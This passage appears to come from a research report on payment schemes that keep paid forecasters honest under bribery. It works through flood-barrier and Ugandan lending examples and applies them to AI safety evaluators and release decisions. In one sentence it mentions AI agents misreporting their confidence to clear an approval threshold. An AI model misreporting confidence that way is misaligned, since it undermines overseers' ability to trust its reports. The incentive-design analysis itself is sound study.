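β ≥ 6 × 0.05 / 30 × 10,000/n = 100/n

in millions of dollars. A budget of $100 million is therefore enough for one expert, $5 million for 20 experts and $1 million for 100 experts. Wüthrich and colleagues say that the first figure is unlikely to be feasible, which is putting it mildly for a project that costs at most $130 million. The budget for 100 experts is 1.25% of the project's average cost of $80 million if every probability of a flood is equally likely.

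The budget falls because each additional expert dilutes the influence of the others. With 20 experts, each has a twentieth of the influence on spending and receives a twentieth of the accuracy payments. A bribe of a given share of the project therefore shifts an expert's report as far as it would if there were only one expert, but that shift moves the city's spending only a twentieth as much. The company still pays the share on the whole project, so it gets much less for its money.

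Consulting more experts has drawbacks that the model leaves out. Wüthrich and colleagues note that recruiting them may be expensive and that each has less reason to work hard on a forecast. With 100 experts and a $1 million budget, each has a payment weight of about $3,300. If careful research would change an expert's belief from 0.50 to 0.90, reporting the better forecast would raise their expected payment by only $267. With 20 experts and a $5 million budget, the same research would raise it by about $6,700.

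The required budget depends as much on the city's minimum spending as on the number of experts. If the city spent $1 million when the experts saw no risk, plus $100 million times their average belief, Theorem 5 would require a payment budget of $150 million for 20 experts. If the minimum were zero, no finite budget would be enough. When all the experts honestly report 0, the company has no existing spending to pay a share of, so the first small bribe costs it almost nothing.

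The city could also react less strongly to the experts, by spending between $55 million and $105 million. The slope would fall by half and the minimum would almost double, so a budget of about $680,000 would be enough for 20 experts. But the city would spend $25 million too much if the experts were certain that no flood was coming, and $25 million too little if they were certain of a flood. Saving a few million dollars in accuracy payments would not justify errors of that size unless such extreme forecasts were very rare.

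### How much of the budget is really necessary

The theorems prove neither success nor failure for a wide range of budgets. For 20 experts, Theorem 5 guarantees honesty from $5 million upwards. Theorem 4 proves that every scheme fails if the budget is at most 0.05 × 122 / (16 × 130) million dollars, or about $2,900, which is about 1,700 times smaller.

In this example, it is possible to calculate exactly when adaptive payments stop working. Because spending rises in a straight line, the mechanism reduces to the quadratic rule with a payment weight of β/(3n). An expert promised a share C raises their report until

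(β/3n) × (r − q) = C × 100/n

so the report rises by 300·C/β, and the city's spending rises by 30,000·C/(n·β). For a very small share, the company gains v times that increase and pays C times the spending that would have happened anyway. It therefore profits from some bribe whenever

β < 30,000·v / (n · f(Q))

With 20 experts and a 5% profit, bribery stops being profitable at a payment budget of 75/f(Q), where f(Q) is the city's planned spending and both amounts are in millions of dollars. The company's best opportunity comes when the experts see no risk and the city would spend only $30 million. In that case, a payment budget below $2.5 million fails to prevent bribery. If the experts honestly report 0.90, the city already plans to spend $120 million, and a budget of $625,000 is enough.

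| Number of experts | Every scheme fails up to | Adaptive payments fail below | Theorem 5 guarantees honesty from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $219,000 | $50 million | $100 million |
| 20 | $2,900 | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| 100 | $420 | $500,000 | $1 million |

Theorem 5 requires twice the budget that the mechanism needs here because its proof must cover decisions that are steep in some places and flat in others. The proof counts only the half of the incentive that follows the slope. When the slope is the same everywhere, the half that the payer spreads evenly is just as useful.

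The city could save more by lowering the fixed part of the payments. With β = $2.5 million, the formula pays the 20 experts at most $1.25 million in total, even if all of them report 1 and the flood comes. An expert who reports 1 and is wrong still receives about $20,800. If the city subtracted that amount from every payment, the worst forecast would earn nothing, the experts' incentives would stay the same, and the maximum total would fall to about $833,000. This is enough to deter the company, so the smallest budget that works for 20 experts is between $2,900 and $833,000.

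The upper figure is the useful one for planning because a known payment scheme achieves it. Theorem 4 leaves open whether another scheme could work for much less.

### A simulation based on loans in Uganda

Wüthrich and colleagues also simulated the mechanism for a lender who asks a borrower's neighbours how likely the borrower is to repay. They based the simulation on a study they conducted in 2021 with Makerere University in Uganda. They asked residents of four villages to estimate the chances that local farmers would repay a loan, and they lent about $80 each to 79 farmers, 85% of whom repaid in full. The study included both fixed fees and payments for accuracy, but not the adaptive-payment mechanism.

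In the simulation, each borrower's repayment probability is drawn from a distribution that matches the villagers' average estimates. The people who supply forecasts, whom the paper calls recommenders, have beliefs that vary around the true probability about as much as the villagers' estimates varied. The lender earns 20% on a repaid loan and loses the whole amount otherwise. It gives every borrower at least a minimum loan, and lends more when the recommenders' average report is higher. The briber might be a friend whom the borrower has promised 10% of the loan.

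A lender that gave everyone a full loan without asking any recommenders would make an average profit of 2% of the loan (0.85 × 20% − 0.15 × 100%). With 10 recommenders, the lender's best choice of minimum loan and cut-off earns 1.86% of a full loan after the accuracy payments, slightly less than it would earn without asking. With 500 recommenders it earns 3.75%, and with 1,000 it earns 4%. Wüthrich and colleagues found that 10 recommenders could also be worthwhile if the lender reacted less strongly to their reports.

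In the simulation, the researchers set the budget at the level Theorem 5 requires and assumed that every recommender was honest. They did not test whether people would refuse a bribe, so the results show only whether honest reports would be worth their price to the lender if the theorem's assumptions held.

The number of recommenders is also a problem. In the most profitable setting for 500 recommenders, the required budget is only about 1% of a full loan. On a loan of $80, 500 people would share less than a dollar, which would persuade few if any of them to check whether their neighbour could repay. With the same decision rule but only 10 recommenders, the budget would have to be about half the loan. The lender can avoid that expense by raising the minimum loan, but then makes less use of the reports it pays for.

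## Theory: pass/fail certificates and bribes the theorem does not cover

The guarantee against bribery in Theorem 5 requires that the decision change gradually with the reports, that it never fall to zero, and that the briber pay a share of the whole decision. A pass/fail certificate breaks the first two conditions, and a briber can break the third by choosing a cheaper form of payment. The published papers do not work out most of these cases, so the derivations and dollar figures below without a named source are new applications of the same formulas.

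### Why a jump defeats every budget

Suppose a regulator approves a model only if the evaluator reports at least a 0.95 chance of a year without a serious incident. The evaluator believes the chance is 0.949. Under the quadratic rule with a payment weight of $1 million, reporting 0.95 costs the evaluator 50 cents in expected accuracy payments and turns a refusal into an approval. A weight of $1 billion raises the cost to $500, but an evaluator who believes the chance is 0.9499 would still lose only $5. For any weight, some beliefs are so close to the threshold that a trivial bribe covers the loss.

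Wüthrich and colleagues show that no other payment scheme or decision rule solves this. Their example of a jump is a city that builds a bridge only if the chance of staying within budget is at least 0.8. For a single evaluator, the full version of their Theorem 1 puts the minimum error at

(1/16) × Λ² / (δ × (β/γ) × ln 3 + Λ)

where Λ is the most that the target decision can move when the evaluator's belief changes by up to δ. If the decision is gradual, Λ shrinks along with δ. At a jump of size d, Λ never falls below d, however small δ becomes. Letting δ shrink to zero removes the only term that contains the budget and leaves an error of at least d/16.

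If refusal counts as 0 and approval as 1, d/16 is about six percentage points in the chance of approval. This figure allows for a regulator that switches to the best available alternative. A regulator that keeps the pass/fail rule makes a much bigger error near the line, because it approves a model outright that it meant to refuse. The result concerns evaluators with a conflict of interest, but a briber who has to pay for influence does no worse. The pass/fail rule jumps at the line, so its sensitivity there is infinite, and by Theorem 4 every finite budget fails for some beliefs.

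### What payment still protects

Accuracy payments can still protect beliefs that are further from the line. Let G be the briber's total gain from approval and τ the pass line. Moving an evaluator from a belief q up to the line costs at least b(τ − q)²/2, and the briber will not pay more than G. The bribe is therefore unprofitable whenever

τ − q > √(2G/b)

This is Boutilier's limit for a stake known only to lie within a range, here from zero to G. To protect every belief more than a margin m below the line, the payer needs b = 2G/m². That is 200 times the briber's gain for a margin of 0.1, 800 times for 0.05 and 20,000 times for 0.01.

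If a developer would gain $1 billion from approval, protecting a margin of 0.1 therefore requires a payment weight of $200 billion. If the payer also adds $100 billion to every payment so that the evaluator never owes money, an honest evaluator who assigns a probability of 0.90 can expect to earn $181 billion, which nobody will pay for a safety report.

The payer can put less money at stake by replacing the quadratic rule with a single bet at the pass/fail line, the extreme version of Boutilier's advice to concentrate the penalties there. An evaluator who recommends approval receives $500 million after a quiet year and pays $9.5 billion after an incident. The bet is fair for an evaluator who puts the chance of a quiet year at 0.95. One who puts it at 0.85 expects to lose $1 billion, which is exactly the most the developer could afford to pay. In general, the two amounts must add up to G/m,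 instead of the 2G/m² required by the quadratic rule. Here that reduces $200 billion to $10 billion, but ten times the developer's gain still depends on one evaluator's judgement.

How much the unprotected margin matters depends on where the line is. Boutilier points out that if a payer sets the line at its own break-even point, a wrong decision close to the line costs it little, because at the line it is indifferent between the two decisions. Suppose a quiet year with the model is worth $5 billion to the public and an incident costs it $95 billion. The public then breaks even when the belief that the year will be quiet is 0.95. Approving a model at 0.949 costs the public $100 million on average, and approving one at 0.85 costs $10 billion. An unprotected margin of 0.1 is therefore far too wide in this example, even though keeping it to 0.1 already takes an absurd amount of money.

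### Raising the line, or asking about the bribe

If every evaluator has the same known stake in approval, the payer can allow for exaggeration by requiring a higher report for approval. Lovén and Tarkoma call this higher threshold the reserve. An evaluator with the break-even belief who reports the reserve loses as much in accuracy payments as approval is worth to them. With b = $1 million, a stake of $1,250 and a break-even belief of 0.90, the reserve is 0.95. All evaluators who believe at least 0.90, and only those, find it worthwhile to report 0.95 or more. The regulator therefore approves exactly the models it wants to approve, even though many of the reports are false.

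Lovén and Tarkoma also prove that the pass/fail cutoff need not be sharp, as long as the chance of approval rises steeply enough. In this example, it could rise evenly from zero at 0.925 to certainty at 0.95 and sort the models just as well. If the slope is too gentle, some mistakes get through, but a small shortfall in steepness does little harm.

The method works better for a stake that comes with the job than for a bribe. An honest evaluator whose belief is 0.92 would report 0.92, and the regulator would refuse a model that deserved approval. The developer would then have to bribe the evaluator to get the right decision. The method also fails if the reserve is above 1, because no report can be that high. With G = $1 billion and a break-even belief of 0.90, this happens at any payment weight below $200 billion.

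A regulator usually cannot tell whether someone has bribed the evaluator. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (Cowgill, 2026) proves that this uncertainty alone rules out perfect honesty. If an expert could have either of two different stakes at every belief, and the payer asks only for a forecast, the payer can make honesty optimal for both kinds of expert only by ignoring the forecast. This is true even if payments are unlimited and the two stakes are almost equal.

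Suppose a bribed and an unbribed evaluator hold the same belief and both report it. They receive the same accuracy payments, so if honesty is optimal for both, their expected incomes must change with their belief at the same rate, and the gap between those incomes must be the same at every belief. That gap equals the bribe multiplied by the chance of approval, so the chance of approval must also be the same at every belief. Theorem 5 avoids this problem because a large enough budget makes the briber offer nothing, so the payments have to keep the evaluator honest at only one stake.

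Cowgill's solution is to ask forecasters to report their stake in the decision as well as their forecast. In the paper's main example, a firm lets a manager expand a factory if the manager's forecast of high demand and private gain from expansion add up to at least 1, and charges the manager one unit if demand turns out low. The manager then has no reason to lie about either number. However, a manager with a private gain of 0.5 can expand at a forecast of 0.5, while one with a gain of 0.1 needs a forecast of 0.9. A firm may accept this difference, but a safety regulator that copied the scheme would approve more dangerous models for evaluators with larger bribes. The regulator also cannot ask about the bribe and then ignore the answer when it decides, because it would have to compensate bribed evaluators for filing an unfavorable report, and unbribed ones would claim to have been bribed.

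### Replacing the line with a lottery

A regulator could also remove the jump by approving models by lottery, with a probability that rises gradually with the report. Wüthrich and colleagues note that the decision in their model can stand for the probability of a yes-or-no choice. Theorem 5 then applies to a briber who promises to pay the evaluator if the model is approved, provided that even the worst report leaves some chance of approval.

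The condition min f > 0 stops small bribes from being almost free, but it is awkward to meet in AI safety. A lender can meet it by giving every borrower a small loan and writing off the losses, as in the Ugandan simulation, but a regulator would have to approve some models that the evaluator considers certain to cause an incident.

For one evaluator and a developer who gains $1 billion from certain approval, Theorem 5 requires these payment budgets:

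| Chance of approval for the worst report | Chance rises to 100% between reports of 0.85 and 0.95 | Chance rises to 100% across all reports from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.9 trillion | $588 billion |
| 5% | $1.1 trillion | $108 billion |
| 10% | $486 billion | $49 billion |
| 50% | $30 billion | $3 billion |

No regulator could defend the cheap schemes. If the chance of approval starts at 5% and rises gradually across all reports, a model with a 50% chance of causing a serious incident would be approved 52.5% of the time. The regulator would also have to stop developers from reapplying, because a 5% chance every month adds up to a 46% chance within a year. Treating the 5% as a limited release instead of a chance of full approval would be reasonable for a product whose harms grow with the number of users, but not for one that a single user could turn into a weapon.

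Other research supports some randomness near the pass/fail cutoff. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, study a journal whose contributors can exaggerate their results with some effort. The journal's best policy is to raise the cutoff for guaranteed publication and publish results just below it by lottery. Some results that don't deserve attention still get published, and some exaggeration continues. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds that the best random mixture of tests is never worse than the best fixed test when candidates can game it. In its experiments, mixing two tests helped when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard, and adding more tests helped little.

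These schemes do not meet the condition of Theorem 5. The journal's lottery covers only results near the cutoff, and the weakest results have no chance. A regulator that tossed a coin between pass lines of 0.93 and 0.97 would replace one jump in the chance of passing with two half-sized ones, and an evaluator whose result fell just below either line could still take a bribe to misreport it slightly.

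Boutilier suggested in 2011 that randomizing the decision, with strong enough penalties near the pass/fail threshold, could restore honesty, though it would sometimes mean choosing the worse option. Cowgill's theorem shows that when the payer is unsure of the stake, this approach can shrink the lie but not remove it. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes the same tension for AI agents that must state high enough confidence to act without approval. Among deterministic rules that never penalize higher confidence, a sharp threshold is best for the overseer, but it also makes agents misreport.

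### Paying only for the increase

Even a gradual decision that never falls to zero is safe from bribery only if the briber pays a share of the whole decision. A briber who pays only for the increase over the honest decision can make a profit at every finite budget.

Suppose that the decision rises in a straight line with one evaluator's report, with slope ℓ, and that the briber offers c for each unit by which the decision exceeds the honest one. An evaluator who raises the report by x gains cℓx and loses bx²/2 in expected accuracy payments, so the best choice is x = cℓ/b. This raises the decision by cℓ²/b. The briber keeps v − c on each unit, which gives

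briber's profit = (v − c) × cℓ²/b

The profit is positive for every c between 0 and v and highest at c = v/2. Provided that the report does not reach 1 first, the decision then moves by

shift in the decision = vℓ²/(2b)

and the briber earns v²ℓ²/(4b). As with a cash bribe, a larger payment weight shrinks both amounts but never removes them.

For example, suppose a regulator allows a release in proportion to the reported probability, and a full release is worth $1 billion to the developer. With a payment weight of $10 billion, the developer buys an extra five percentage points of release and makes $25 million. With a weight of $200 billion, it buys a quarter of a percentage point and makes $1.25 million. A developer that knew the evaluator's belief exactly could buy twice the shift by paying cash for a particular report, because it could offer just enough to cover the evaluator's loss.

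In the flood barrier example, the cost of a bribe depends heavily on its form. With 20 experts and a $5 million budget for accuracy payments, a construction company that promised one expert a share of the whole project would owe about $100,000 for moving a report from 0.90 to 0.95. If it paid the same percentage on the increase alone, it would owe $208 and make $12,500 on the extra work. The budget that guarantees honesty when the bribe is a share of the whole project therefore gives no protection when the bribe is a share of the increase.

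Consulting more experts also no longer helps if the company pays each expert for the increase that their own report causes, because the city overspends by the same total however many experts share the budget. To limit the overspending to $1 million, the city would need a payment budget of $750 million.

### How a briber could know the honest decision

To pay only for the increase, the briber has to know what the decision would have been without the bribe. The evaluator is a poor source, because it could make the increase look larger by understating its honest belief. But a developer usually has its own test results, and it may have seen a draft of the report.

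The briber often needs only a rough guess of the honest decision. The evaluator's incentive to exaggerate depends on c and not on where the briber starts counting, so a guess that is too low by e just adds c × e to the bribe. The briber can still make a profitable offer as long as e is less than vℓ²/b. In the release example, the developer can underestimate the honest decision by almost ten percentage points when the payment weight is $10 billion, but by less than half a point when it is $200 billion. If the guess is too high, the evaluator may earn too little from the bribe to accept it.

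Theorem 5 covers a briber who pays for the whole decision, counted from zero, and so overpays by including what the evaluator would have decided honestly. Accuracy payments therefore work better against a briber who knows little about the likely result. A pass/fail certificate removes this protection. If the developer expects its model to fail, the honest decision is zero, so a bribe payable on approval pays only for the increase.

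### A rival who wants a refusal

The briber in Theorem 5 gains when the decision goes up. A rival gains when it goes down, and might promise the evaluator a sum payable on refusal. With full approval counted as 1, the chance of refusal is 1 − f, and the same argument applies with 1 − f in place of f. The condition becomes

β/v ≥ 6∇ / (1 − max f)

where v is now the rival's gain from a certain refusal. The decision must therefore stay below full approval. If a model could be certain of approval, a rival could offer a small bribe that costs it nothing unless it works.

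To deter bribes from both a developer and a rival, the regulator has to keep the chance of approval above 0% and below 100% for every report. Suppose the chance is 5% for reports up to 0.85, rises to 95% at 0.95 and stays there, and each side stands to gain $1 billion. Theorem 5 and its mirror image then require a payment budget of $972 billion, and even the safest model is refused approval one time in 20. With a pass/fail line, a rival can bribe an evaluator whose belief is just above the line as easily as a developer can bribe one whose belief is just below it, so the unprotected margin extends to both sides of the line.

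Wüthrich and colleagues consider only one briber at a time. If the decision rule is linear and both sides promise shares, the evaluator responds to the difference between the two offers, so a budget that deters each side alone also deters them together. The proof does not extend to other decision rules, because it limits how far the report can move from the truth and does not cover a report that a rival has already moved.

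Opposing bribes need not cancel out if each side pays only for changes in its favor. The evaluator can collect from only one side, so the higher bidder wins. The losing side gets a worse decision than if nobody had paid, so it has reason to offer more than the v/2 a lone briber would choose. If two opponents with equal stakes can see and top each other's offers, they keep bidding until c reaches 2v. The decision then moves four times as far as a lone briber would move it.

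## Theory: what a safety report can be scored against

To score a forecast, the payer has to see what happened. The flood theorems assume the payer can, because whether a flood comes doesn't depend on what the city builds. An AI system causes incidents only if someone deploys it. A regulator that refuses a system never finds out whether it was dangerous, so it can't score the report that led to the refusal.

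The lender in the Ugandan simulation refuses nobody, so it sees whether each borrower repays, but a safety regulator can rarely risk approving every system.

### When the regulator refuses

Suppose a regulator approves a system only if the evaluator reports at least a 0.95 chance of a quiet year. The regulator pays the evaluator b(o·r − r²/2), where b is $1 million, r is the reported chance, and o is 1 if the year is quiet and 0 otherwise. If it refuses approval, it cancels the payment. An evaluator who believes the chance is 0.90 earns nothing by reporting that number but expects $403,750 by reporting 0.95, and so has a reason to inflate the report without any bribe from the developer.

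A flat fee for refusals can correct this. Suppose the fee is $451,250, which is what an evaluator with a belief of 0.95 expects from an approval. An evaluator who believes 0.90 then loses $47,500 on average by reporting 0.95, compared with only $1,250 when the regulator sees every outcome. The loss is larger with the fee because an evaluator who approves gives up a certain payment for one that depends on the outcome. Compared with refusing, reporting 0.95 earns the evaluator $47,500 more if the year passes without an incident and $902,500 less if there is one. Evaluators whose beliefs are just below the pass line are still cheap to bribe, since one who believes 0.949 expects to lose only $950 by reporting 0.95.

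The fee has to be set accurately. At $470,000, evaluators would refuse every system they rated below about 0.97. An evaluator could also refuse every system without testing it and collect the fee each time. And because reports of 0.10 and 0.94 earn the same amount, the evaluator has no financial reason to say which is true, though a developer would want to know when deciding whether the system is worth fixing.

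### When the report picks one of several options

The choice is often wider than yes or no. A regulator might choose between two sets of safeguards, for example, and then see only how the chosen set performs. Othman and Sandholm analysed such decisions in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), focusing on a payer who picks the option with the highest reported chance of success. They proved that if the reports alone determine the choice, no payment can make honesty about every option strictly the best policy, because the payment can't penalise a lie about an option that nobody tries.

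A common form of the quadratic rule fines the forecaster b(o − r)². For a single forecast, this is as good as the rule used so far, but it can reward a false report when the regulator uses forecasts to choose between safeguards. Suppose b = $100,000, and the evaluator gives safeguards A a 0.90 chance of a quiet year and safeguards B a 0.02 chance. An honest forecast brings an average fine of $9,000 if the regulator chooses A but only $1,960 if it chooses B, because near-certain failure is easy to predict. The evaluator can therefore lower its average fine by reporting 0 for A, so that the regulator chooses B.

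The payment b(o·r − r²/2) avoids this problem. An honest evaluator expects b·q²/2, which is higher for safer options, so the evaluator wants the regulator to choose the safest one. Othman and Sandholm proposed the same rule, apart from its scale. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, call such rules quasi-strictly proper, meaning that they strictly reward honesty only about the option the payer takes. Chen and Kash also work out every proper payment for every way of choosing, including random choice.

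Even a good rule can fail when several forecasters report in turn and the payer rewards each for improving on the last. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Earlier forecasters put the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last forecaster agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If they say so, the company picks wind, and the forecaster earns nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If they also claim that wind is hopeless, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and the forecaster expects to profit from correcting the solar forecast.

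In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a payer who always follows an expert's recommendation can strictly reward the expert for revealing only the best option and its expected value to the payer. A regulator who always followed an evaluator's recommendation could not also strictly reward the evaluator for revealing whether an expected loss comes from frequent minor harms or from a small chance of catastrophe.

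The payments that achieve this work like shares in the payer's project. In the earlier example, a quiet year was worth $5 billion to the public and an incident cost it $95 billion. An evaluator with a one-millionth share would gain $5,000 after a quiet year, lose $95,000 after an incident and receive nothing after a refusal. This evaluator would recommend approval only if they put the probability of a quiet year above 0.95, as the public would want. Shares in the developer would not have the same effect, because their value doesn't reflect most of the harm to other people. Oesterheld and Conitzer also conclude that no expert may hold a position that profits from the project's failure.

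A one-millionth share is far too small to outweigh a large bribe. To outweigh a $1 billion bribe, an evaluator whose actual estimate is 0.85 would need a 10% share, which again makes the stakes impossibly large, as with the single bet at the pass/fail line.

Wüthrich and colleagues point out that the papers on decision scoring rules leave out experts with an outside interest in the decision. Their own theorems include that interest but assume that the payer always sees the outcome. Neither set of results covers an AI release decision, where the evaluator has an outside interest and the payer doesn't always see the outcome.

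### Releasing refused systems at random

Chen and Kash show that strictly proper payments exist if the payer has some chance of taking each option. The payer divides the payment by the probability of the option it took. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students have reason to prepare evenly for all the questions only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

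Suppose the regulator releases 1% of the systems that would otherwise fail. An evaluator reports 0.90 with b = $1 million, which would normally bring $495,000 after a quiet year and a debt of $405,000 after an incident. The regulator now multiplies these amounts by 100 and pays them only if it releases the system:

| What happens to the refused system | Chance, if the belief is 0.90 | Payment |
|---|---|---|
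| The regulator keeps it off the market | 99% | $0 |
| Random release, quiet year | 0.9% | $49.5 million |
| Random release, incident | 0.1% | −$40.5 million |

The average payment is still $405,000. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows that the expected payment is multiplied by the chance of taking an option and the scaling divides it by the same number, so the two cancel. The average cost of a lie is therefore also unchanged. This method compensates for the missing outcome but doesn't make a bribe any less profitable.

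The harm to the public is much more serious than the size of the payments. With the values above, releasing a system that has an even chance of causing an incident costs the public $45 billion on average. Releasing such systems 1% of the time therefore costs an average of $450 million per system. The regulator could lower the chance of release to 0.01%, which would reduce that cost to $4.5 million, but it would then have to multiply the payments by 10,000. For a system that might help someone build a biological weapon, no regulator could defend even a 0.01% chance of release. Evaluators would probably expect the regulator to cancel the release, and the incentive works only if they believe it will go ahead.

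*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids the need for random choice by making two or more forecasters compete for a fixed sum. None can then gain just by steering the payer towards a predictable option, so the payer can always take the best one. This removes a distortion that the payments create, but it doesn't offset an outside bribe.

### Scoring against a test

A payer can avoid the problem by asking evaluators to forecast something the payer can measure whether or not it approves the system. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) call this a proxy in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*. In the simplest version, the payer has private evidence about one of the options, and the evaluators forecast what that evidence will show. Their payments no longer depend on the decision, so the payer can always choose the option that looks best.

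For AI, the proxy could be the result of a secret test that the regulator runs on every system, such as whether a fixed set of attacks gets past the safeguards. The result could arrive within days. The regulator would have to set details such as the token budget in advance, because the UK AI Security Institute's results changed so much with that budget.

Lying costs an evaluator less when the report is scored against a weak proxy for safety. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the evidence is favorable two thirds of the time for a good option and one third of the time for a bad one. If a safety test were equally unreliable, an evaluator who gave a system a 0.90 chance of being safe would forecast a 0.633 chance of a pass. Overstating the chance of safety as 0.95 would raise that forecast only to 0.65. The forecast moves a third as far as the safety estimate, so under the quadratic rule the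 lie costs a ninth as much, or $139 instead of $1,250. In general, if safe systems pass with probability h and unsafe ones with probability f, the payment weight has to be 1/(h − f)² times as large to keep the cost of lying the same. For a test with h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the weight has to be only about 1.6 times as large.

A leaked test is worse than a noisy one. A developer that learns the questions can train its system to pass them, and the evaluator can then honestly forecast a pass for a dangerous system. This makes the people who write and run the test better targets for a bribe than the evaluator. Wang and Pfeiffer's other versions, for a payer without evidence of its own, have a similar weakness. In one, the payer gives an adviser a share of its profit in return for evidence, which it uses as the proxy. This works only if the adviser does not collude with the forecasters.

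A later, more thorough test would usually be a better standard. A second team could spend several months on the system, with more computing power and newer methods of attack, and the payer would reward the first evaluator for predicting what that team finds. Such tests are expensive, but the payer can safely pick a random sample of systems to retest. If it retests one system in ten, it can multiply the accuracy payments by ten for that system and pay nothing for the rest. The teaching assistant's method then requires money and laboratory time, but nobody has to release a dangerous model. Inspectors in other trades already have their work rechecked in this way.

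The deeper test will also contain errors, some of them the same as the first evaluator's. If both teams overlook a type of attack, the first evaluator earns a good score for a false reassurance. The developer could hand over a safer version for the retest unless someone else has kept a copy of the original. A briber could also pay the second team, but it would have to do so before knowing which systems the payer will select, or find and approach the team quickly afterwards.

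### Scoring against incidents

Counting incidents over a fixed period is a more direct measure of what the public cares about than any laboratory test. But it is slow and works only for released systems. If the period is a year, the developer may have replaced the model before the evaluator receives a score.

Counts are also very noisy when incidents are rare. If each release has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious incident, a regulator would need about 300 releases to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The quadratic rule makes this worse because its penalty for hiding a rare risk is tiny. Counting near misses or smaller failures would provide more data, but an evaluator who predicts minor failures well may still be wrong about catastrophes.

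The developer often learns of an incident first and has a strong interest in how others classify it. It might call the incident minor, blame the customer, or delay disclosure until the period has ended. A rival has the opposite interest and could try to cause an incident or exaggerate one. The payer would therefore need someone independent to decide what counts, and both the developer and the rival would have a reason to bribe that person too.

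### Scoring against other evaluators

Peer prediction pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's reports, so the payer can calculate the score without waiting for an outcome. Rewarding agreement alone would encourage every evaluator to approve everything, so some methods compare how often evaluators' reports match on the same system with how often they match on different systems.

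For example, suppose half of all systems are safe and two evaluators each judge a system correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on the same system 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). One evaluator's verdict on one system matches the other's verdict on a different system 50% of the time. The payer scores them on the difference, 0.18. Two evaluators who approve everything agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they score zero.

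But if a briber tells both evaluators to approve the same half of the systems, their reports always match on the same system and match half the time on different ones. This raises their score to 0.50, so they earn almost three times as much as honest evaluators, before counting the bribe.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to testing and training language models. Its theorems cover a single participant who deceives while the others are honest, and it leaves collusion largely to future research. Wüthrich and colleagues knew of no peer prediction model that allowed for outside interests in the decision. Another difficulty is that AI safety evaluators may not be independent, since they may use the same benchmarks and depend on the same developer for access. If the developer shows all of them an unusually well-behaved version, they will agree on a wrong conclusion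 even if nobody is bribed.

Some related methods also require participants to start from the same beliefs. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, conclude that prediction markets that settle without an outside outcome need this assumption to elicit honest reports. AI evaluators would struggle to meet it because experts disagree so much about the risks before they see any test results.

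Agreement is therefore a poor basis for a large payment when bribery is the main concern. It could still help a payer decide which reports to retest.

### When someone can change the outcome

Accuracy payments can give people a reason to make their forecasts come true. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, describe a prediction market on terrorist attacks that rewards terrorism and a company's market on a product launch that rewards sabotage. An evaluator who has found a way around an AI model's safeguards could make a forecast of an incident come true by leaking the method.

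A payment of b(o·r − r²/2) gives a single evaluator no reason to cause an incident, because the evaluator receives b·r more after a quiet year than after an incident, whatever they report. Evaluators who report in turn and share one payment may have a reason. Suppose b = $1 million, the first evaluator reports a 0.95 probability of a quiet year, and the second lowers it to 0.60. If the second evaluator receives the difference between the payments for the two reports, they gain $271,250 after an incident and lose $78,750 after a quiet year, so causing an incident would be worth $350,000 to them.

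The payer can remove this incentive by paying each evaluator separately for their own report, but paying 20 evaluators this way could cost 20 times as much as one shared payment. Shi and colleagues prove that, with n participants, any mechanism that never rewards harmful actions must, in the worst case, pay on the order of n times as much as one without that protection.

Useful actions taken in response to a report can also distort it. Suppose an evaluator believes a system has a 0.60 chance of a quiet year, and that any report below 0.95 will make the developer fix it, raising the chance to 0.98. With b = $1 million, an honest report of 0.60 brings an expected payment of $408,000, because the fix makes a quiet year more likely than the report said. A report of 0.94 also triggers the fix but brings $479,400, so the evaluator has a reason to understate the problem even without a bribe.

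*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), is about forecasts that change what they predict. Their example is a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads to social distancing and so prevents the rise. They recommend a separate forecast for each possible response. An AI evaluator could give one probability for the system as tested and another for the system after a fix. But the payer would see the outcome for only one of the two systems, which brings back the problem of the untried option. Retesting a stored copy of the original system would solve this if the evaluator had forecast the result of that test.

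A developer can also change the recorded outcome without changing the real one. If a system has a 0.90 chance of a year without a serious incident, and its developer can conceal half of all serious incidents, the chance of a year with none on record is 0.95. An evaluator who knows this maximizes the expected accuracy payment by reporting 0.95. The developer gets the higher number without paying the evaluator anything, and a larger accuracy payment gives the evaluator more reason to report 0.95 instead of the true 0.90.

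## Theory: several evaluators, deposits and undisclosed pay

Bribing several evaluators sometimes costs more than bribing one and sometimes costs almost nothing, depending on how their reports combine into a decision and what each evaluator loses by filing a false one. In Wüthrich and colleagues' flood example, the payment budget needed to guarantee honesty falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of experts, but a committee that votes is much easier to corrupt.

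### Paying only for decisive votes

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can control a majority vote at almost no cost by offering a different payment for decisive votes. In the main example, three neighbours own a green area, and a developer offers to buy it for a very low price and build houses on it. The sale needs two votes, and all three neighbours would lose by it. The developer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss if that vote is decisive.

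If the other two neighbours vote the same way, the third can't change the outcome and gains the penny by voting yes. If they split, a yes vote causes the sale, but the developer covers the third neighbour's loss and adds the penny. Each neighbour therefore does best by voting yes. When all three do, no single vote is decisive, so the developer gets the land for three pennies in bribes.

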